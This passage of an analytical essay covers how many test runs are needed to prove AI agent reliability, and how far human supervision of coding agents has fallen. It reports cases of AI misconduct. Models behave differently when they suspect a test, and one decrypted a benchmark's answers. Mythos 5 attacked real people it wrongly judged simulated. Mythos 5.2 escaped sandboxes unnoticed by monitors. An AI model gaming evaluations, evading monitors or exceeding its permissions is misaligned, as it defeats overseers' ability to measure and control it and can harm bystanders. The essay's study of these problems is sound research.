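If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, the cost of engineering each nine stays constant, while the cost of proving it rises tenfold each time. Suppose a nine costs $1 million to engineer. Proving it starts to cost more than engineering it at the sixth nine if each test run costs $1, and at the fourth if each run costs $100.

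An agent that only just meets its target will also almost certainly fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. For a 90% chance, it needs a failure rate of about one in 285,000, which is 1.5 nines better than the claim. About 47,000 runs with one failure would support the claim as well as 30,000 with none. But if the developer changes the agent to fix that failure, the earlier runs were done on a different agent from the one being tested.

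### Miles and hours

In the best-known use of this arithmetic, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate no worse than that with 95% confidence, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's driverless fleet has only now covered about that distance, and it did so while already in service.

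Measuring a failure rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving if the cars are as safe as human drivers. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

Counting a more common event shortens the test. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, pointed out that seat belts and air bags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal when no one is driving. If so, comparing all crashes, rather than only fatal ones, may be enough, and that would take about a million miles. An agent's developer could similarly count attempts to exceed permissions, including those that a safeguard blocks. This method depends on a stable ratio between the common event and the rare one, which a new model could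 change by making fewer but more damaging attempts.

Software engineers had reached the same limit decades earlier. Showing that a system fails catastrophically no more than once per billion hours, the figure used in aviation, takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish such rates. Adding backup software doesn't reduce the testing needed. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail together once in 10 billion hours only if their failures are independent, and confirming that independence takes as much testing as measuring the pair's failure rate directly.

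Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about even. Any stronger claim requires evidence beyond that record.

How much a clean record adds depends heavily on how confident testers were at the start. This is also the main point of *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list by a researcher whose group reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem. Testers start with some confidence in a car because nobody builds one without many precautions. Suppose an agent either fails once in a million tasks or has a hidden flaw that makes it fail once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean runs, someone who gave the flaw a 10% chance should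 lower that to 0.6%, while someone who started at 50% should still give it 5%. Engineers can justify starting with high confidence when they understand why a machine works, but nobody understands a large language model that well.

### Cheap runs, expensive judgements

Testers can run a thousand copies of an agent at once. Those copies would finish 30,000 runs in five hours if each task took ten minutes, but they would need ten days if each took eight hours.

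METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated. Broken tasks are also one reason METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons.

Judging whether an agent failed takes little effort when the failure leaves an obvious trace. When Anthropic searched for unauthorized access, it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Other failures, such as a wrong figure in a financial report, leave no such trace to scan for.

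Grading errors can distort the failure count in either direction. A wrong answer key, like those in the original τ-bench airline tasks, can make a correct run look like a failure, which someone then has to investigate. Missed failures are a bigger problem. A grader that detects only half of them doubles the number of clean runs required, and if it can't detect a certain kind of security hole, no number of runs will show that such holes are rare.

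The runs must also cover enough different tasks. Suppose testers run 100 tasks 300 times each and see no failures in the 30,000 runs. If the agent always fails on 1% of real tasks, there is still a 37% chance that none of those tasks is among the 100. For failures that depend on the task, the rule of three applies to the number of tasks, so this test shows only that the agent fails on fewer than 3% of real tasks. Creating 30,000 different realistic tasks is much harder than running 100 tasks 300 times each.

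Even then, the tasks are only a sample of what the testers expected. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before release can't fully predict how a system will behave in complex surroundings, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) adds that even a flawless test measures the system at a single point in time. Test results for agents soon go out of date because developers replace models within months. Each replacement restarts the count, unless there is reason to think the new model shares the old one's strengths.

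Official guidance is far from requiring many nines. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI testing framework gives, as an example threshold, more than 80% of sampled outputs judged acceptable. Fourteen runs without a failure would show an 80% success rate with 95% confidence.

### When the model suspects a test

All of these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as it would at work. But unlike a car, a language model can often detect that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

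A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In Anthropic's own audit, an automated judge used readings of the model's internal activity to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little or nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

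In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line therefore improved the newer model's reliability on this task by 0.7 nines. The study took a couple of days and covers a single task and a single added line, which peralice picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post.

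*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found the opposite pattern. It studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and all six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. These results suggest that a model's guess about what the testers want affects its behavior more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

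A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also do harm directly. During a hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that recognizes a benchmark may also look up the answers. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

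More test runs don't solve any of these problems. If an agent fails ten times as often at work as in tests, 30,000 clean test runs support a claim of three nines at work instead of four, and a million more runs would leave the same gap of one nine. Measuring the gap requires comparing test results with real use, and OpenAI has begun to track it. This comparison can't be made for failures too rare to appear in either setting.

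### Forecasting from the worst cases

Kalra and Paddock wanted developers to find other kinds of evidence. Their study's suggestions include accelerated tests, simulation, mathematical modelling and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec. For language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a method that extracts more information from each test prompt.

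An ordinary test runs each prompt once and records whether the model misbehaved. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the *probability* that each prompt produces the bad behaviour, for example by running it many times. Most prompts turn out to have tiny probabilities, but a few have larger ones, and much of the risk comes from those. The method takes the ten worst prompts and fits a line to show how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. If *p* is the probability for the worst of *n* prompts, the line amounts to

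−ln p = C·n^(−b)

where *C* and *b* come from the fit. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 triggers the behaviour 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 triggers it 1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will trigger the behaviour about 5% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. The developer learns this without having run 100,000 prompts.

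The researchers checked such forecasts against larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how common the risky prompts would be, which is closer to a failure rate. With 1,000 prompts, those forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average, or nearly 0.8 nines, so the method can distinguish three nines from five but not reliably from four. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the prompts, was off by a factor of thousands.

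These results have several limits that matter for agents. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when real use differs from the tests. Their experiments on misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions. A model's word probabilities give the risk of a fixed answer in one pass, but estimating the risk for an agent that works for hours would require running the whole task many times. Extrapolating from the worst known cases also can't reveal a kind of failure that none of the test prompts comes close to causing.

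### Stress tests, gradual release and proof

A stress test puts the agent in situations where a particular failure is likely. Suppose one real task in 1,000 gives an agent the chance to delete a live database. If testers stage 3,000 varied situations like this and the agent deletes nothing, its failure rate in them is below one in 1,000. Across all tasks, that is less than one in a million. Ordinary testing would need three million runs to show the same thing.

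The calculation needs a reliable figure for how often the dangerous situation arises. The employer can get this from logs without waiting for a disaster, but *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that such information may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Stress tests also cover only the dangers someone thought of. Jones and colleagues note that a deliberate search for failures can find some that would never occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

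An agent's ordinary work also provides evidence, since every task that people review is a trial. If reviewers catch 80% of failures, 37,500 clean tasks provide about as much evidence as 30,000 perfectly graded ones. The employer can then extend the agent's freedom in stages. After *n* clean tasks, the failure rate is below 3/n, so the next *n* tasks should bring at most about three failures on average. Each doubling of the agent's workload therefore risks the cost of about three failures, which is $1,500 if a failure costs $500 and $30 million if it costs $10 million. Many companies would accept the smaller risk.

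Gradual release also depends on noticing failures, and that is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes, AISI asked models to break out while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, 凤凰网 reports, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

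Formal proof doesn't require counting failures. If engineers can state a requirement precisely, they can sometimes prove that a program meets it for every possible input. A rule such as "no command from this agent reaches the backup server" is short enough to state, and the software that enforces it is ordinary code. An agent can also supply a proof with each program it writes. A proof checker then accepts or rejects that program, so it no longer matters how often the agent is wrong. A proof doesn't catch mistakes in the specification, though, and nobody can write a specification for what makes a memo helpful or a refund sensible.

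### Could evidence set the pace?

The table gives the time that a service would need to show each nine through clean, fully monitored work.

| Nines to show | 100 tasks a day | 10,000 tasks a day | 1 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 month | Under a day | Minutes |
| 4 | 10 months | 3 days | Under an hour |
| 5 | 8 years | 1 month | 7 hours |
| 6 | 82 years | 10 months | 3 days |
| 7 | 820 years | 8 years | 1 month |

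At Tesla's pace, engineers gain a nine every 20 to 30 months. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day can demonstrate each nine in that time through the sixth but not the seventh, while one that runs 100 tasks a day falls short at the fifth. Developers also replace their models, which makes the problem worse, because eight years of evidence would describe a model withdrawn long before.

Evidence is unlikely to be the bottleneck for work where failures are ordinary. Most such work needs one to three nines, and an employer can collect the evidence in days or weeks at a tolerable cost, as long as someone can recognize a bad result. For severe and irreversible failures, almost no single employer could demonstrate seven or eight nines, and it may observe nothing informative until a disaster happens.

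Developers could pool records from all their customers, which would move many services from the left of the table to the right. That works only if customers report their failures and use the agent in similar ways. Otherwise, it is quicker to change what has to be proved. For example, an administrator can immediately check whether an agent has a backup password, whereas testing can't show that the agent would misuse the password less than once in 100 million tasks.

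## Have agents been left unsupervised before the nines arrived?

Employers can let an agent work alone before it has been proven reliable. But if the pace of autonomy depends on nines of reliability, people should have stopped supervising agents first where failures do little damage or are easy to catch, and seldom anywhere else. Enough time has passed since Karpathy's October 2025 interview to check this against the record.

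### Karpathy changes how he works

In October 2025 Karpathy called coding agents "net unhelpful" on his nanochat project. By December he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating about 80% of it to an agent, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). In March 2026 he said he had hardly typed a line of code since. He had also put an agent in charge of his home's lights, heating, pool and security system.

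He described the same turning point in another 2026 interview, with the investor Sequoia, which *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarizes. Over the December break he kept asking the agent for more, the results kept coming out fine, and he "can't remember the last time" he corrected it.

He clearly revised his view of what coding agents can do, which bears on the abilities he listed as missing in October. He doesn't revise his estimate of a decade or his claim about nines in either account.

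He also still distinguishes between casual and professional software. He told Sequoia that vibe coding lets more people make software, while professionals who use agents are still responsible for quality. Reading the agents' code sometimes gives him "a little bit of a heart attack" because it is bloated and brittle. In his menu app, an agent linked customers' payments to their accounts by matching email addresses. That worked until a customer used two different addresses, so a quick trial would probably have missed the fault.

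Karpathy now expects tasks to be automated in order of how easily software can check the results, since developers can train models on tasks that software can check. The Decoder reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of 1,000. This added three nines in a month, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. However, the gain was limited to one class of error, and software could count every occurrence.

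### Which actions do people stop approving?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the broadest data on this question. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers built on Claude. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions.

| Action | Risk | Autonomy |
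|---|---|---|
| Checking that a system is running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

These examples exaggerate the pattern because they come from the extremes, but Anthropic also found few groups of actions that were high in both risk and autonomy. One exception was the riskiest group it lists, hiding code that steals access keys, which scored 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests.

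Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task with 100 calls would contain 0.8 irreversible ones on average, though they probably cluster in certain jobs. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop. The true share is probably lower, because Claude sometimes marked calls as having human involvement when they had none.

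Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent, which is what the pacing claim predicts so far. But programmers also build these tools, and would probably have adopted them first even if reliability had been equal in every field. Harder work got less supervision, with a person involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. This is probably because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

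Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the setting. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

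The longest turns grew quickly. In October 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had passed 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth in the longest turns was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

If that is right, people were limiting agents' autonomy more out of habit and lack of trust than because the agents were short of nines. The evidence is suggestive at best. A turn can last longer because the task is bigger or the model is slower, the mix of users was changing, and Anthropic sells the product. Data on how Anthropic's own staff use Claude fits the pacing claim better. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and they stepped in less often, down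 from 5.4 times per session to 3.3.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The study excluded non-interactive use, in which no one exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity, and it probably gets the least supervision.

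### Who still reads the code?

A programmer who lets an agent run freely can still read the finished code before it goes live. On GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored, the amount of code to read has grown fast. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. The September total was 110 million, about six times the figure for March.

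*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

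| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person other than the author | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

As the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the number that received a written comment from a reviewer rose by about two thirds, so people didn't review less in total. But the number that no second person reviewed grew about ninefold.

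Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. Reverts and quick fixes don't capture outages, undiscovered defects or code that is becoming hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting it, which is less likely when fewer people read the code.

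Growth also makes the revert rate look too low when reverts come late, because each revert is counted against the current volume of work, which is larger than it was when the original change was made. At this company's rate of growth, a two-month delay makes the rate look about 15% too low, and a one-year delay about 60% too low. The flat revert rate is therefore decent evidence about bugs that surface quickly, but poor evidence about security holes that go unnoticed for a year.

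The company is an extreme case, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder version of the same trend in the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI use, the same share as before coding agents. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests.

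The review rate fell below 30% among developers the study calls "fleet operators", apparently those who run many agents at once. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, so this group was already skipping review before agents arrived. Reviewers were also writing fewer comments per line on everyone's code, with or without AI.

Some companies have dropped human review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." StrongDM sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, and a flaw in it could be expensive, so the pacing claim would not predict unsupervised work there.

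More often, people seem to review less thoroughly under pressure. Developers in the same study reported fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing found it no easier to keep up.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The other changes, about 12%, needed neither.

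Anthropic's headline figure is higher. In September, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). But an agent can lead work that people check, and Anthropic measures oversight separately.

| Setting | What lacked a person | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' agents built on Claude | Tool calls with no sign of a person in the loop | At least 27% |
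| Claude Code, experienced users | Sessions in which every action went through automatically | Over 40% |
| He and colleagues' company | Pull requests that no second person reviewed | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that no person steered or contributed to | About 12% |

None of these figures exactly measures the share of work that was unsupervised. The first two rows could overstate it because someone may have checked the result later, and the third because the author may have read the agent's code carefully before submitting it. The DeepMind figure could understate it, since a person can steer a change without ever reading it.

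### Useful below the first nine

Agents became useful for whole projects while still failing at most of them. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, and lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

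This is a small gain in nines, from 0.01 to 0.23. At that pace, adding a full nine would take almost five years, slower than Waymo or Tesla. But the odds of success rose 27-fold. Over the next year, the same gain in nines would bring the success rate to 65%, while another 27-fold rise in the odds would bring it to 95%. Two scores aren't enough to show which is the better guide. Nines are a poor measure of progress for an agent that still fails most of the time, because they rise little until failures become uncommon.

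They are also a poor guide to when people will start using an agent whose work they check. Suppose a professional charges *H* for a project, an attempt by an agent costs *A*, and inspecting the result costs *R*. If the client hires the professional whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first saves money when its success rate *p* satisfies

p > (A + R)/H

If a project costs $600, an agent's attempt costs $20 and inspecting the result costs $50, trying the agent first saves money when it succeeds more than about 12% of the time. Doing so raises the average cost to $655 at a 2.5% success rate and lowers it to $422 at 41.3%. The best agent would have crossed the 12% threshold within about a year while still far from its first nine (90% reliability), provided the client can recognize bad work.

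OpenAI's researchers seem to be in this position. The company says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judge the results. By November its agents were completing 46% (0.27 nines) of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and failing 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs trained models. Yet Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that its heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

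METR's longest software tasks show a similar gap between occasional and dependable success. Cotra reports that, of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Someone who can test the result and try again can benefit from all 14, while someone who can't can depend on only the four.

### Three explanations

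There are three plausible explanations for why people approve fewer of their agents' actions while the agents remain unreliable, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Unsupervised use has outrun reliability | Serious defects and incidents increase after a delay, mostly in work nobody checked |
| Agents are already reliable enough for these tasks | Unchecked work causes no more loss than checked work, even after a year or more |
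| Supervision has moved from each step to the final result | People approve fewer steps but still check finished work before it takes effect |

A shift to checking results explains the most evidence. It fits how experienced Claude Code users approve less and interrupt more, and how people decide what to build but leave the details to the agent. It also explains why agents that fail half of their research tasks are worth paying for. Driverless cars changed in a similar way when people left the driver's seat but stayed available to help remotely.

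Checking only the result doesn't help with actions that can't be undone. If all of an agent's actions go through automatically, the irreversible ones are unsupervised, however carefully someone reads its code afterwards.

A move to final checks also doesn't explain the 32% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company that no second person reviewed. Most changes there got an AI review, but it is uncertain how much protection that gives. According to The Decoder, Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and found that automatic review by Claude would have stopped roughly a third of them before release. Catching a third of failures adds only 0.18 nines. But those bugs had already slipped past existing checks, so the reviewer may catch a larger share of ordinary bugs.

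For the changes that nobody but the author saw, the two remaining explanations are that agents are reliable enough or that people have left them unsupervised too early. The stable revert rate favours sufficient reliability. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, which favours the same explanation, although it could also reflect a change in what people use the tool for. The reports of skipped reviews, and the incidents in which agents broke into outside systems, favour the view that people have left agents unsupervised too early.

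Both could be true, for different kinds of failure. Agents may be reliable enough that ordinary bugs cost a company less than the reviews that would have caught them, while rare, severe defects are still too frequent. Revert rates and success rates would not reveal this, because for at least the first year they would look much the same whether a company's agents had written almost no security holes or nobody had found the holes yet.

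To tell them apart, a company could leave a random sample of changes unreviewed and compare the damage they later cause with the damage from reviewed changes. If review cuts the rate of severe defects from 2 in 1,000 changes to 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 23,500 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company in He and colleagues' paper produced enough pull requests for that. If the rates are 2 and 1 in 100,000, each group needs about 2.35 million changes, and the company would have to accept the risk of leaving that many unreviewed.
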